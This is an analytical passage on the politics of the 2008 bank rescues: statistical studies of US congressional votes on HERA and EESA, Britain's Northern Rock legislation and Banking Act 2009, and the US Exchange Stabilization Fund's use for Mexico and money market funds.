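Voters, bankers and party leaders all pressed members of Congress over the rescue, and several groups of researchers have tried to determine which pressures affected the votes. Their results bear on whether an earlier request could have passed, because some of these pressures already existed in the spring of 2008 and others began only with the crash.

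### How a roll-call study works

A roll-call study starts with a list of how each member voted. Researchers add facts about each member, such as local unemployment, donations from an industry, the margin of the last election and an ideology score, which places the member on a left-right scale based on past votes. They then estimate how strongly each fact is associated with a yes vote when the others are held constant.

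*The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi 2009; final version published 2010) is the most detailed study of the 2008 votes. It covers both EESA and HERA, the latter under the name American Housing Rescue and Foreclosure Prevention Act. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi assume that members vote yes when the influence of their district and donors, plus a random element, outweighs any ideological dislike of the bill.

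In their simplest version, each fact adds to the probability of a yes vote or subtracts from it. For House Republicans voting on HERA in July, the estimate was:

chance of a yes = 0.015 + 6.66 × default rate − 0.866 × ideology score + 0.028 × log of donations

The default rate is the share of local mortgage debt at least 30 days late. Donations are the amount the finance industry gave the member in an average two-year election cycle. The formula uses the logarithm of this amount, so each doubling of donations has the same effect. The table applies the formula to three imaginary Republicans who each received $105,000.

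| Imaginary Republican | Default rate | Ideology score | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member | 5.5% | 0.55 | 23% |
| Harder-hit district | 7.4% | 0.55 | 36% |
| More conservative member | 5.5% | 0.72 | 8% |

The typical member's 23 percent matches the share of Republicans who actually voted yes, 45 out of 194.

These results are correlations. Banks may give money to members who already agree with them, which would link donations to votes even if no donation ever changed a vote. A more important limit for judging the officials' claim is that a study of one vote compares members on the same day, so it cannot measure the effect of anything that influenced them all in the same way, such as the fall of Lehman or a plea from the president. It can estimate which Republicans were most likely to vote yes in July, but not how many would have done so in April.

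### Mortgage defaults and the July housing vote

Mian and his co-authors had unusually good data on local hardship. They used zip code default rates from the credit bureau Equifax, up to the end of 2007, to calculate rates for each congressional district. They studied only Republicans because almost every Democrat voted for the bill.

Among Republicans, the default rate in a member's district had almost no correlation with the member's ideology (−0.007), so the effects of the two could be separated. One standard deviation is roughly how far a typical member is from the average. A default rate one standard deviation higher, or about 1.9 percentage points, went with a 12.6-point increase in the chance of a yes vote. A position one standard deviation further right on the ideology scale went with a 16.3-point decrease.

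Several checks suggest that mortgage defaults influenced votes. The rise in defaults between 2005 and 2007 predicted a yes vote, but the level in 2005 did not, so the result probably doesn't come from the kind of member that poor districts elect. Defaults on credit cards and car loans made no difference, although they were common in the same places as mortgage defaults. Members who had won by less than 4 percentage points responded about twice as strongly to mortgage defaults, though only 18 districts were that close. Finance-industry donations had no detectable effect on the July vote.

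Conservative members responded much less to defaults in their districts. The same rise in defaults was associated with an 11-point increase for a Republican with an average ideology score, a 21-point increase for one who was a standard deviation more moderate, and almost none for one who was a standard deviation more conservative. Mian and colleagues conclude that ideology lets politicians commit in advance against intervention, even in a severe crisis. They say they can't tell whether the resistance comes from the members themselves or from voters who share their views.

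### Finance money and the October rescue vote

The EESA analysis covers donations that finance, insurance and real estate firms made through their political action committees (PACs, which raise money for candidates), as well as donations from individual employees. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and JPMorgan were the biggest donors in the 2008 cycle. The average House Republican received about $163,000 per cycle from the industry and the average Democrat about $138,000.

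Members who received about 2.6 times as much campaign money from the financial industry (one standard deviation more on a logarithmic scale) were 6 percentage points more likely to vote yes on 3 October. The estimate ranges from about 4 to 13 points depending on which other factors the model includes, and it was 10 in the paper's first draft, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2008). Ideology mattered more. The difference between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's ideology scores was associated with a gap of about 30 points, close to the actual gap between the parties (73 percent of Democrats and 46 percent of Republicans voted yes).

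Conservatives seemed to respond less to donations, too. The 6-point effect was about 12 points for a member one standard deviation to the left of the House average and close to zero for one equally far to the right. This result is less robust than the one for defaults. The difference shrinks as the researchers let other district characteristics change the effect of money, and is statistically indistinguishable from zero in their most demanding version.

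The best evidence that money changed votes comes from members who were retiring. They no longer needed campaign funds, so donations should predict their votes only if donors had picked members who already agreed with them. Donations predicted the votes of members seeking re-election but not those of the retirees. The group of retirees is small, though, and the paper gives its size as 24 in one place and 34 in another.

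Another, simpler explanation is that nearly all retiring members voted yes, leaving little difference in their votes for donations to explain. *The Financial Bailout Bill Heads Back to the House* (Binder and Spindel, 2008) reported this pattern for the 29 September vote. Mian's team estimated that on 3 October, a retiree with typical donations was about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes than a colleague running again. Since 61 percent of the House voted yes that day, this also implies that nearly all retirees did. The test therefore shows that retirement freed members to vote yes, but it shows much less about the effect of donations.

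Another economist used committee seats to study the link between donations and votes. Members of the Financial Services and Ways and Means committees attract more finance money, but their membership had almost no direct relation to the first rescue vote. The economist could therefore isolate the part of each member's donations that came with the committee seat, and that part was still linked to a yes vote. This does not settle whether donations swayed votes either, because members may seek those committees because they are friendly to banks, or learn there to fear a bank collapse. In the study's basic model, an increase of one standard deviation in donations raised an average member's chance of a yes vote from 49 to 74 percent. That is about four times the effect Mian and his co-authors found, so the estimate depends heavily on how researchers build the model.

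*An Analysis of the Financial Services Bailout Vote* (Couch, Foster and colleagues, 2011) overstates how well donations, along with party, tenure and committee membership, explain the first House vote. It reports that these factors explain almost three-fourths of the variation, but its figure of 72.2 is the percent concordant, which means that the model would give a randomly chosen yes voter a higher probability of voting yes than a randomly chosen no voter about 72 percent of the time. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time. The models from Mian's team explain between 11 and 22 percent of the variation in the October vote, so most of what decided individual votes is missing from the data.

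Later work on the Dodd-Frank Act is a better test of whether money affects votes, because it follows the same people over time. *How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money?* examines House members who had voted for the act and later faced bills to weaken it. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Fifty Shades of Green* (2017), each $100,000 that a Democrat received from finance raised the odds of breaking with the party by 13.9 percent. For a member with a 20 percent chance of switching, that is a modest increase, to about 22 percent. If the correlation between donations and votes in September 2008 were entirely causal, winning the missing 12 votes with money alone would have taken about 60 percent more in donations for every member of the House.

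### Why Ramírez finds less room for ideology

Ramírez, an economist working with the FDIC's research center, reached a different conclusion in *The $700 Billion Bailout*. He calls the role of ideology limited and emphasizes legislators' power, which he measured with an index from a company called Knowlegis. The index ranked members by committee posts, leadership positions, success in shaping bills, and federal money won for their districts. The median score was 16.2 and the highest was 97.3.

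In September, members who scored ten points higher on the power index were about 16 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Donations from financial PACs made a yes vote more likely only among members who scored above roughly 14, a little more than half the House. Ramírez interprets the donations as investments that bring banks the best return when they go to members who can push an agenda. But the most powerful members included the party leaders and committee chairmen who had negotiated the bill, so the index may partly measure loyalty to the leadership.

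The two studies disagree about ideology mostly because Ramírez includes party membership in the same model. Nearly all Democrats have negative ideology scores and nearly all Republicans positive ones, so it is hard to separate the effects of party and ideology. He notes that if he drops either one, the other becomes statistically significant. Binder and Spindel's analysis suggests a further reason. The most conservative Republicans and the most liberal Democrats both opposed the September bill, so ideology had opposite effects in the two parties. These effects largely cancel out in a model that fits a single left-to-right slope to both.

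The two studies nearly agree on the 3 October vote, by which time many Democrats had changed their minds. Ramírez's basic estimate for the effect of ideology is −0.33, and that of Mian and his colleagues is −0.32. Ramírez's case that ideology played a limited role rests on the first vote and on models in which power seems to explain more.

Studies differ more over why 58 members switched from no to yes. Ramírez attributes the switches largely to the American Bankers Association (ABA), which represents mostly small and medium-sized banks and had lobbied for higher deposit insurance. The shares of such banks rose relative to the market on 1 October, when the Senate passed a bill that included the increase. He finds that ABA donations were associated with switching among less powerful members, and concludes that "in all probability" the second vote would have failed without the association's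 pressure.

That conclusion goes well beyond his evidence. The bill passed with 263 votes, so it would have failed without the ABA only if the ABA was responsible for at least 46 of the 58 switches. His model classifies 86.9 percent of members correctly, but a model predicting that nobody switched would have been right about 86.7 percent of the time. He also compares the switchers with everyone else, including 204 members who voted yes both times and so could not switch to yes. Mian's team made a better comparison, using only the 228 members who had voted no in September. Among those members, finance donations in general had no significant effect. Members were more likely to switch if more of their constituents worked in finance, and less likely if they were conservative.

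### Members' own shares

Legislators' personal investments were also associated with their votes. Tahoun and van Lent (2016), in *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and the Stabilization of Financial Markets*, used the annual disclosures that members must file to identify those who owned shares in banks and life insurers. In 2008, 126 of the 434 House members did. Using a statistical model, they estimated that these investors had a 67 percent chance of voting yes in September, compared with 41 percent for other members. In October, the figures were 73 and 54 percent.

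People who believe in banks are more likely both to buy bank shares and to want to save banks, so the gap does not prove that members voted out of self-interest. The two scholars tried to separate the explanations by looking at members who had owned financial shares in earlier years but no longer did. These former investors were no more likely than others to vote yes. This is some evidence of self-interest, but a member who sold bank shares before the crash may also have lost faith in banks. Members whose spouses had pension plans also voted in line with how those plans performed in 2008, which is stronger evidence because members had little control over the plans' performance.

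The sums were not enormous. House members together held between $23.3 million and $74.5 million in financial firms, an average of $185,000 to $591,000 for each member who invested. A fall as large as the stock market's on 29 September would have cost each of these members about $17,000 to $53,000 on average. The link between holdings and votes was stronger among members who had no opponent in November, which fits the idea that members follow their own interests when voters can't punish them. Tahoun and van Lent advise caution, because they observed the members mainly at one point in time.

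### Close races, polls and lost seats

Fear of voters clearly influenced the September vote. Binder and Spindel counted more than fifty contested House seats, and the members holding them voted overwhelmingly against the bill. Members who had won in 2006 with less than 60 percent of the vote also tended to oppose it. Even in safe seats, however, barely a third of Republicans voted yes. Before the second vote, political scientists predicted that moderate Republicans in safe seats were the most likely to switch to yes. Their model listed 16 names, according to Good Authority's *Is that a $700 billion bazooka in your pocket?* (2008), but about 25 Republicans switched, so the list missed several.

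The evidence from the Senate is weaker. Couch and colleagues found no significant relation between a senator's vote and the number of years before the next election. With only 99 votes to study, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Polls did not show members clearly what the public thought, because the results depended on how the question was worded. In a CBS/New York Times poll in the second week of October, 28 percent approved of "the economic bailout plan" that Congress had passed, and about ten days later 32 percent did. Pollsters who avoided the word "bailout" found more support. In September the Pew Research Center had asked whether the government was right to be "potentially investing billions to try and keep financial institutions and markets secure". This wording states the plan's purpose and presents the money as an investment, while the CBS question used the critics'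 name for the plan and gave no reason for it.

Members also heard from people who cared enough to call. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio said his office had received thousands of calls and emails about the proposal, and he did not think a single call had been positive. District opinion also seems to have affected votes. Tahoun and van Lent used a survey of 32,800 people, taken around the election, that asked about the "$700 Billion Bank Bailout Plan". Members from districts with more opponents were less likely to vote yes, especially on the second bill. Because the survey came after the vote, some people may have been repeating what their representative had told them. But using opinion data from before the vote, which exist only by state, did not change the results on members' wealth.

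Members had some reason to fear that voters would punish them for supporting the rescue. In the study of committee seats, supporters were also more likely to lose their seats in 2008 or 2010, though the difference was smaller in districts where many people worked in finance. The analysis was simple, and Democrats, who had cast most of the yes votes, lost heavily in 2010 for many other reasons. Even so, the evidence doesn't show that voting yes was safe for members in close races.

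### What could have been different in the spring of 2008

Members' ideology could not have changed between April and October. The ideology scores that Mian's team used correlate almost perfectly with those from the previous Congress, and the conservatives who resisted in October, when markets were collapsing, would have resisted at least as firmly in April. Any bill to put public money into banks would therefore have had to pass mainly with Democratic votes.

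Mortgage defaults were already high and putting pressure on members before Bear Stearns fell, since the default rates that predicted the July vote were those of December 2007. That pressure was evident on 8 May, when the House voted 266 to 154 for the $300 billion mortgage insurance program that later became part of HERA. No Democrat voted against it, and 39 Republicans voted for it despite a White House veto threat. Defaults seem to have influenced Republican votes somewhat less than they did in July, and ideology more.

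This vote weakens the officials' claim that nothing large could pass in the spring. Four months before Lehman failed, the House was willing to commit a very large sum to the mortgage crisis, and the main obstacle was the administration. The comparison is limited because insurance costs money only when borrowers default, and it went to homeowners before it helped any bank. Still, the Treasury could have offered to drop the veto threat in return for a fund for bank capital. Such a bill could have lost 55 of its 266 supporters and still passed the House by two votes. In September, 95 Democrats voted against a bank rescue, but that bill offered homeowners very little.

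These studies offer no evidence that mortgage defaults would have helped a bill for the banks alone. Across the House, local mortgage defaults had no significant effect on either vote on EESA. Higher defaults were clearly associated with switching to yes only among Democrats who had voted no in September.

The Treasury could also have gained some support from banks in April. They had donated for many years, so their relationships with members of Congress already existed. But lobbyists work hardest for something their clients want, and most heads of large firms had not wanted new capital. Small banks might have been easier to win over, since the Treasury could have put higher deposit insurance into a spring bill. The ABA's members would have wanted it less urgently, though, before depositors became frightened.

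An earlier vote would have come six months before the election instead of five weeks. The extra time might have helped members in close races, but it would also have given their opponents longer to campaign against a bailout whose purpose voters could not yet see.

Before the crash, the Treasury could not have supplied the pressure that financial losses put on members of Congress. Among Democrats who voted no in September, those whose districts had one standard deviation more households earning over $200,000 were about 20 percentage points more likely to switch four days later. Among Republicans who voted no, a similar increase in finance jobs was associated with about a 14-point increase. These estimates come from small groups, 95 Democrats and 133 Republicans, but they are consistent with the idea that the stock market's fall between the votes changed some members' minds. In May, those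 constituents and the members who owned bank shares had much less to fear.

Ramírez argues that even in September, unemployment and foreclosures were not yet "high enough" in enough districts. His estimates support this only in part. For a member of median power, an extra percentage point of unemployment went with an increase of about 3.5 percentage points in the chance of a yes vote in September, but for members who scored above about 20 on his power index, higher unemployment went with a lower chance. If he is right about the members below that score, a bill for the banks alone would have done worse in the spring, when fewer people had lost their jobs.

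## Britain's bank rescue laws of 2008 and 2009

Parliament passed the *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008* on 21 February, three weeks before the run on Bear Stearns. The Act let ministers take over any British bank or building society (a mortgage lender owned by its customers). The British Treasury therefore already had this power in the spring of 2008, while the US Treasury was keeping its plan for the banks away from Congress. Only one large British bank had needed rescuing when the Act passed, and the government had already stopped the run on it. If one contained failure was enough for Parliament, the American officials' claim may be true of Congress but not of legislatures in general.

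### The run on Northern Rock

Northern Rock was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, with assets of more than £100 billion. It raised over 70 percent of its money from wholesale lenders, such as other banks and investors, compared with about 50 percent for the average British bank. Those lenders pulled back in August 2007, and on 14 September Northern Rock announced an emergency loan from the Bank of England. Savers queued outside its branches and withdrew about a fifth of their deposits in three days. On 17 September the Treasury promised to guarantee the rest, and the queues disappeared.

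The government was now supporting a bank that it could neither close safely nor take over. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, explains why in *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). British law treated a failed bank like any other insolvent company, so depositors would have waited months for their savings. The Treasury put the possible loss to taxpayers at £2–10 billion. Repaying depositors directly would have taken 10 to 12 weeks because the bank's staff closed accounts by hand, with a likely error rate of 25 percent. No law let ministers take over the company, and nobody had drafted one.

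From 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks, ran exercises that exposed the lack of a settled way to handle a large insolvent firm. The Treasury did not make this a priority while the economy was doing well. It began work on a consultation paper in early 2007, but the run on Northern Rock happened before the paper was published. Edward Leigh, who chaired the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, complained in UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) that "nothing much was done to remedy this weakness".

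### Three days in Parliament

For five months the government looked for a private buyer for Northern Rock. In January 2008 it offered to guarantee up to £27 billion of bonds to help a buyer raise money, but it received only two detailed bids, one from a group led by Virgin and one from the bank's own managers. The Treasury estimated that either bid would need a subsidy of £1.9–2.2 billion, while public ownership would need £1.3 billion if the Treasury could later sell the bank for £1.2 billion. Under European Union rules on state aid, the guarantees could not last more than six months unless Britain submitted a plan for the bank by March.

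The government announced the nationalization on 17 February. The table shows what happened to the bill. Most of the dates come from HM Treasury's *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008). The votes come from a BBC report copied by News Sniffer, from BBC News' *Northern Rock bill clears Commons* (2008) and from UK Parliament's *Banking (Special Provisions) Bill* (2008).

| February 2008 | Stage | Yes | No |
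|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Government publishes the bill | | |
| 19 | House of Commons votes on the principle | 367 | 164 |
| 19 | House of Commons approves the final text | 293 | 167 |
| 20 | House of Lords debates the principle | | |
| 21 | House of Lords adds independent audits, against the government's wishes | 154 | 142 |
| 21 | Both houses settle their differences, and the bill becomes law | | |
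| 22 | Treasury takes over Northern Rock | | |

The audit requirement was dropped the same day. The Commons sent the bill back with its reasons, and the Act's provisions on transferring banks do not include the requirement.

The Conservatives, then in opposition, had promised to let a bill on Northern Rock alone through quickly, although they would vote against it. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2008) records Philip Hammond's protest that they had instead received 17 clauses and two schedules covering every bank and building society. A Conservative government had nationalized the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1971 with a two-clause bill. Hammond refused to give ministers "a blanket power to nationalise banking institutions" and said that standing powers needed proper consultation. He also asked, "Where's the fire?" Northern Rock's depositors were using their accounts normally, and nobody was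 queuing.

Members who supported nationalization disliked the timetable too. The Liberal Democrats said the policy had been their idea months earlier, but they wanted more than one day for the bill. Another member, who approved "wholly" of the bill, said the timetable was not defensible.

Alistair Darling, the chancellor (finance minister), replied that a bill about a single company would have been a "hybrid" bill, subject to a special procedure that could take years. So Britain got a general power partly because of a procedural rule. When a member asked why the Rolls-Royce bill had been so short, Darling answered that he did not know the rules of 1971. He admitted that the provisions might be useful in other cases, but insisted that he was introducing them only because of Northern Rock.

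This way of asking largely avoided the problem that had worried Paulson, because Darling could request power over every bank while talking about one, without saying which might fail next. The bill's breadth still raised concern that other banks were in difficulty, according to WordDisk's *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. The concern was justified, because the FSA was already watching several banks. But the next lender to need the Act, Bradford & Bingley, stayed open for another seven months, so the request does not seem to have started a run.

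### What the Act allowed

The Treasury could act if there was a serious threat to the stability of the financial system, or if a bank had already received public support to protect that stability. Darling called this a "high hurdle". But the Act required only that the step "appears to the Treasury" to be desirable, and some Conservatives suspected that this wording was meant to keep the courts out, which Darling denied. The wording was milder than the outright ban on lawsuits in the US Treasury's September draft.

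Once the Treasury had decided to act, it could transfer a bank's shares to itself, the Bank of England or a private company without the shareholders' consent. It could also split the bank and transfer only some of its deposits, loans or debts. Other clauses let the Treasury set aside any law that stood in the way, suspend legal proceedings against the bank, and protect the directors from lawsuits.

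An order transferring a bank took effect without a vote, and Parliament could only annul it afterwards. The Treasury made the Northern Rock order on the day the Act passed. A Conservative motion to annul it was still waiting for a vote on 2 April, according to the House of Commons' *Deferred Divisions* (2008). Orders on compensation needed the approval of both houses first.

An independent valuer would decide what shareholders received. The Act made a low figure likely because it required the valuer to assume that all public support had ended and that no more would follow, apart from the Bank of England's ordinary market lending. In the worked example, the imaginary firm has $2 billion of equity after its smaller loss if the central bank lends to it, but without the loan a fire sale leaves it $2 billion short. On the Act's assumption, its shareholders would probably get nothing, although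 the firm was solvent until its lenders left.

One member asked whether Northern Rock's board would have accepted help in September if it had known these terms. Darling replied that the bank had run out of money and had little choice. But directors of other banks now knew the terms, which gave them reason both to find a buyer early and to put off asking for help. George Osborne, the Conservative finance spokesman, agreed with Darling that the shares were virtually worthless. He warned that hedge funds would go to court for £4 a share, which would cost taxpayers almost £2 billion.

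The power to take over a bank lasted one year, but orders made in that year stayed in force, and the Treasury could sell what it had acquired at any time afterwards. According to Lords Hansard, a minister assured the House of Lords that permanent legislation would replace the Act. The expiry date gave the government a reason to keep this promise, because it would otherwise lose its power over failing banks in February 2009.

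### From Northern Rock to the Icelandic banks

Northern Rock kept losing money after the takeover. Its loss for 2008 was £1.4 billion, and in August the Treasury announced that it would convert up to £3 billion of its emergency loans to the bank into equity. But the authorities now had some experience, and by March 2008 they had agreed on a list of steps for dealing with a bank in trouble, which the National Audit Office's *Maintaining financial stability across the United Kingdom's banking system* (2009) reproduces. The list started with relaxing regulatory requirements and arranging a sale, went on to loans, guarantees and share purchases, and ended with public ownership under the new Act. The FSA wrote specific plans for three lenders it considered vulnerable: Bradford & Bingley, Alliance & Leicester and HBOS, the country's largest mortgage lender.

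Alliance & Leicester found a buyer, the Spanish bank Santander. HBOS was much bigger, and the FSA searched for a buyer over the summer without finding one. After Lehman's bankruptcy, HBOS was at risk of a run. On 16 September the Treasury considered telling HBOS that it would be closed to new business unless it found a private rescuer, and that night HBOS agreed to a takeover by a rival, Lloyds TSB. Officials regarded public ownership as a last resort, but they could credibly threaten it, which nobody in Washington could do with Lehman.

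The Treasury needed the Act to nationalize Bradford & Bingley's mortgages and personal loans, which it did on 29 September, the day of the first House vote in Washington. In its report on Northern Rock, the National Audit Office concludes that having the powers already in law "proved crucial" to the speed of the operation. Treasury staff also knew the firm and had considered the options before.

On 8 October the Treasury used the Act again to protect British savers from the collapse of Iceland's banks. It moved the retail deposits of Heritable Bank, a British subsidiary of Iceland's Landsbanki, to the savings bank ING Direct, along with those of Kaupthing Edge, a savings business linked to another Icelandic bank. The Treasury could make these transfers because the Act covered deposit-takers incorporated in Britain, whoever owned them, though it did not cover branches of foreign banks.

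### How the Treasury could buy shares in RBS and Lloyds

In the last week of September, officials decided that rescuing banks one by one was no longer enough. Like Paulson, they considered buying troubled assets, but they preferred to recapitalize the banks because other countries had often done it and because they could do it sooner. On 8 October, six days before the US Treasury announced its own share purchases, Darling offered £50 billion of capital and guarantees for up to £250 billion of new bank debt.

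The offer came just in time for Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), one of Britain's largest banks. At the start of October, Treasury papers described its capital as reasonably strong. Less than a week later, RBS could not borrow what it needed, and on 7 October the Bank of England began lending to it secretly, as it had been doing for HBOS since 1 October. These loans peaked at £36.6 billion for RBS and £25.4 billion for HBOS. RBS and Lloyds Banking Group, which combined Lloyds TSB and HBOS, then took £37 billion of capital from the Treasury, about 2.6 percent of Britain's annual output.

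The 2008 Act was probably not the legal basis for these purchases. Its spending clause covers support for a bank that is subject to a transfer order, and the Treasury made no such order for RBS, Lloyds or HBOS. The March list also suggests that the purchases had a different basis, since it ties public ownership to the Act but describes purchases of shares only as "a direct financial commitment". The spending clause also covers guarantees for a particular bank's creditors, so it may have helped authorize the debt guarantees.

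The purchases most likely rested on British ministers' ordinary freedom to make contracts, with Parliament supplying the money through its regular votes on spending. The Treasury did not need a power to force the banks to sell, because they had agreed to. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the banks could raise the capital themselves or take the Treasury's on conditions covering lending, executive pay and dividends. In the United States, the banks' consent would not have been enough, because the US Treasury had no general power to invest in banks until Congress passed EESA.

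This freedom also let ministers act without telling Parliament. As the emergency loans grew, the Bank of England asked the Treasury to cover possible losses, and the Treasury promised up to £18 billion. It should have notified Parliament first, or at least told two committee chairmen in confidence. It told neither Parliament nor the chairmen because it judged the matter too sensitive.

The government introduced its permanent banking bill on 7 October, the day before Darling's offer. The House of Commons' *Banking Bill* had a group of clauses headed "Treasury support for banks". A provision of this kind, reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, lets the Treasury make urgent loans to any bank or financial institution to protect financial stability. Under this provision, the spending clause of the 2008 Act does not restrict the power, so the drafters apparently thought the older clause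 might be too narrow.

### The Banking Act 2009

The government had been consulting on a permanent law since October 2007, and the expiry date prevented further delay. *The Banking Act 2009* (2009), by the law firm CMS, reports that Parliament passed the new Act on 12 February 2009 and that its main parts took effect on 21 February, when the temporary powers lapsed. Hammond got his consultation, and the standing powers came about a year after the temporary ones.

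The Banking Act 2009 created a "special resolution regime" for failing banks. The FSA decided when a bank was in enough trouble for the regime to apply. The Bank of England could then sell all or part of the business to a private buyer or move it to a bridge bank, much as the FDIC did in the United States. The Treasury kept the right to take a bank into public ownership if there was a serious risk to the financial system. The Act also set up insolvency and administration procedures specifically for banks, so a failed bank no longer had to go through the process for ordinary companies.

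The Dunfermline Building Society was the first firm to go through the regime, in March 2009, about five weeks after the Act took effect. The National Audit Office describes the resolution as orderly. The procedure worked for Dunfermline, but Dunfermline was far smaller than RBS or HBOS, so its case is little evidence of how the procedure would work for a bank of their size.

### What a parliamentary majority explains

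The Labour government's majority in the Commons explains much of the difference from Washington. It let ministers set the timetable and pass the 2008 bill in three days. It also removed the danger Paulson feared most, since investors who heard Darling's announcement could assume the Commons would agree. The government's defeat in the Lords lasted only hours. President Bush, by contrast, had the support of both parties' leaders in September 2008 and still lost in the House.

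But Labour's majority cannot explain why Britain had no law before the run, because the party controlled the Commons throughout the years when official exercises were exposing the gap, and ministers never brought in a bill. After the run, they took another five months to introduce one, which the Public Accounts Committee judged in 2012 to be too long (Johnstone, 2012, *Treasury too slow to buy up Northern Rock, says PAC*). The Treasury had started planning for public ownership in September 2007 but held back because it thought nationalization might unsettle investors and damage Britain's reputation as a financial center.

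Even with a secure majority, the British government waited for a visible failure, as Japan's had. That supports the American officials' more modest claim that legislation needed a crisis "at the doorstep", but in Britain the hesitation came from ministers rather than Parliament. If Paulson had been guaranteed a majority in May 2008, his dislike of public ownership might still have kept him from pursuing the April plan.

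The British Act is also weaker evidence against the American officials than it first appears. It let British authorities use a bridge bank, which American and Canadian authorities could already do, according to the British Treasury's explanatory notes. In 2008 the American officials lacked a way to take over an investment bank, and the British Act did not provide one either. It excluded firms, such as brokers, that took deposits only as part of some other business, so Lehman's London brokerage would almost certainly have fallen outside it.

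Even with the Act, Britain needed a huge rescue. The National Audit Office put the Treasury's net spending on bank shares and loans to banks, including Northern Rock, at about £117 billion, or roughly 8 percent of annual output. In November 2009 the Treasury agreed to buy up to £39 billion more shares in RBS and Lloyds, slightly more than it had bought the first time. In 2009 it expected taxpayers to eventually lose between £20 billion and £50 billion. No saver with a British bank lost money, and no bank failed in a disorderly way. The takeover power helped prevent such losses and failures at Bradford & Bingley and the Icelandic banks, but public money and secret loans prevented them at RBS and HBOS.

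### Why Bear Stearns produced no law

Bear Stearns also failed early, and the authorities contained its failure even faster than Northern Rock's. The two cases differed in ways that mattered for legislation.

| | Northern Rock | Bear Stearns |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran | Wholesale lenders, then savers on television | Overnight lenders |
| From emergency loan to new owner | Five months | Two days to agree on a sale |
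| Public support | Guarantees of up to £51 billion, plus loans | $29 billion loan to support the sale |
| Outside deadline | March 2008, under European rules | None |
| New law | Within six months | None until July 2010 |

British ministers legislated because they still had a failed bank to deal with. Savers kept withdrawing money despite the guarantee, private bidders could not raise enough, and the European deadline was weeks away. Bear Stearns, by contrast, had a buyer by Monday morning, and that quick rescue removed the one concrete case US officials could have used to ask Congress for a general power.

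American officials could still have asked Congress for the missing procedure, since its absence was obvious to Geithner and Cox when they testified on 3 April. But the request would have concerned a future failure, and listeners would have wondered which firm the officials had in mind. Darling did not face that question, because the bank he was discussing was already front-page news.

Congress acted much like Parliament when it faced a similar case, the trouble at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in July. But HERA's rescue power covered only particular mortgage institutions. In London, the rules on hybrid bills had pushed ministers toward a law covering every bank. Nothing comparable in Congress discouraged a law written for particular companies.

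## Emergency powers that already existed

In the autumn of 2008, American officials made three large interventions without a new vote of Congress. On 19 September the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds. On 29 September the FDIC used the systemic risk exception to arrange a sale of Wachovia, and on 14 October it used the same exception to guarantee new bank debt across the industry. Each intervention took about ten days or less to authorize. In two of the three, officials stretched an old law well past its original purpose, which is why some people do not want them to have more such laws.

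### Mexico in 1995

Congress created the Exchange Stabilization Fund in 1934 to steady the dollar against other currencies, funding it with $2 billion of the profit the government made by raising the official price of gold. The Treasury secretary controls the fund, subject to the president's approval, and by law no other official may review the secretary's decisions. Few people outside finance ministries paid it much attention for its first sixty years.

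Mexico let the peso fall on 20 December 1994, and foreign investors rushed to withdraw their money. The government had about $29 billion of short-term bonds linked to the dollar outstanding, and only about $6 billion of foreign currency left. The government looked more illiquid than insolvent. On 12 January 1995 President Bill Clinton asked Congress to guarantee up to $40 billion of Mexican borrowing, and the leaders of both parties supported him.

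In January 1995, congressional leaders supported a rescue of Mexico, but many of their members did not. Republicans had just taken control of both chambers, and many of the newcomers refused to vote for a foreign bailout. Many Democrats had fought the 1993 free-trade agreement with Mexico and saw no reason to help now. As the bill stalled, the peso dropped to a new low. On 31 January Clinton gave up on Congress and announced up to $20 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, as part of an international package of nearly $50 billion. The congressional leaders joined him in a statement that he had full authority to do this. Members who would not vote for the loan apparently accepted the president's decision to make it.

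Mexico borrowed much less than the $20 billion and had repaid the loans by January 1997, three years early. The Treasury earned more than $500 million in interest. Congress was angry about the loans and passed a law in 1995 requiring regular reports on them. Senator Alfonse D'Amato of New York also won a restriction on large loans from the fund that lasted until the end of September 1997. Thailand's currency collapsed that July, and the United States put no money into the rescue package in August, partly because of the restriction. After it lapsed, the Treasury pledged money to Indonesia and South Korea.

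The closest precedent for the refusal that Paulson feared in 2008 is the proposed 1995 rescue of Mexico, although Congress never voted on it. The crisis was visible and congressional leaders were willing to act, but members balked at lending public money to an unpopular borrower, and markets fell while they hesitated. The comparison is imperfect because members of Congress in 1995 could refuse knowing that the president had another way to pay, through the Exchange Stabilization Fund. In May 2008 they would not have had that assurance unless someone had thought of using the fund for American firms.

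### The guarantee of money market funds

Money market funds take in cash, buy very short-term debt and promise to pay back $1 for each share. After the Reserve Primary Fund broke that promise on 16 September 2008, investors pulled out of other funds too, and the funds stopped buying the commercial paper that companies relied on. Paulson sent the president a recommendation on 18 September, and Bush approved it the next day in a single sentence (*Memorandum on Use of the Department of the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund*, 2008).

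The purpose of the Exchange Stabilization Fund made it hard to use for guaranteeing money market funds. By 2008 the law let the Treasury secretary deal in "instruments of credit and securities" only in ways consistent with American obligations to the International Monetary Fund, and an American savings product has no obvious connection with those obligations. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Guaranty Program for Money Market Funds* made the connection by saying that worries about the money market funds had strained world markets and "significantly heightened volatility in exchange markets". European banks did borrow many of their dollars from American money funds, so the connection was real but weak.

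Money market funds could apply for the guarantee from 29 September. According to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *U.S. Treasury Department's Temporary Guarantee Program For Money Market Funds*, it took effect if the market value of a fund's shares dropped below $0.995 and the fund then liquidated promptly. Funds in good condition paid one cent for every $100 of shares. The U.S. Treasury Department covered only people who held shares at the close of business on 19 September. Without that cut-off, people with uninsured bank deposits would have had a reason to move them into money funds, which could have started a run on the banks.

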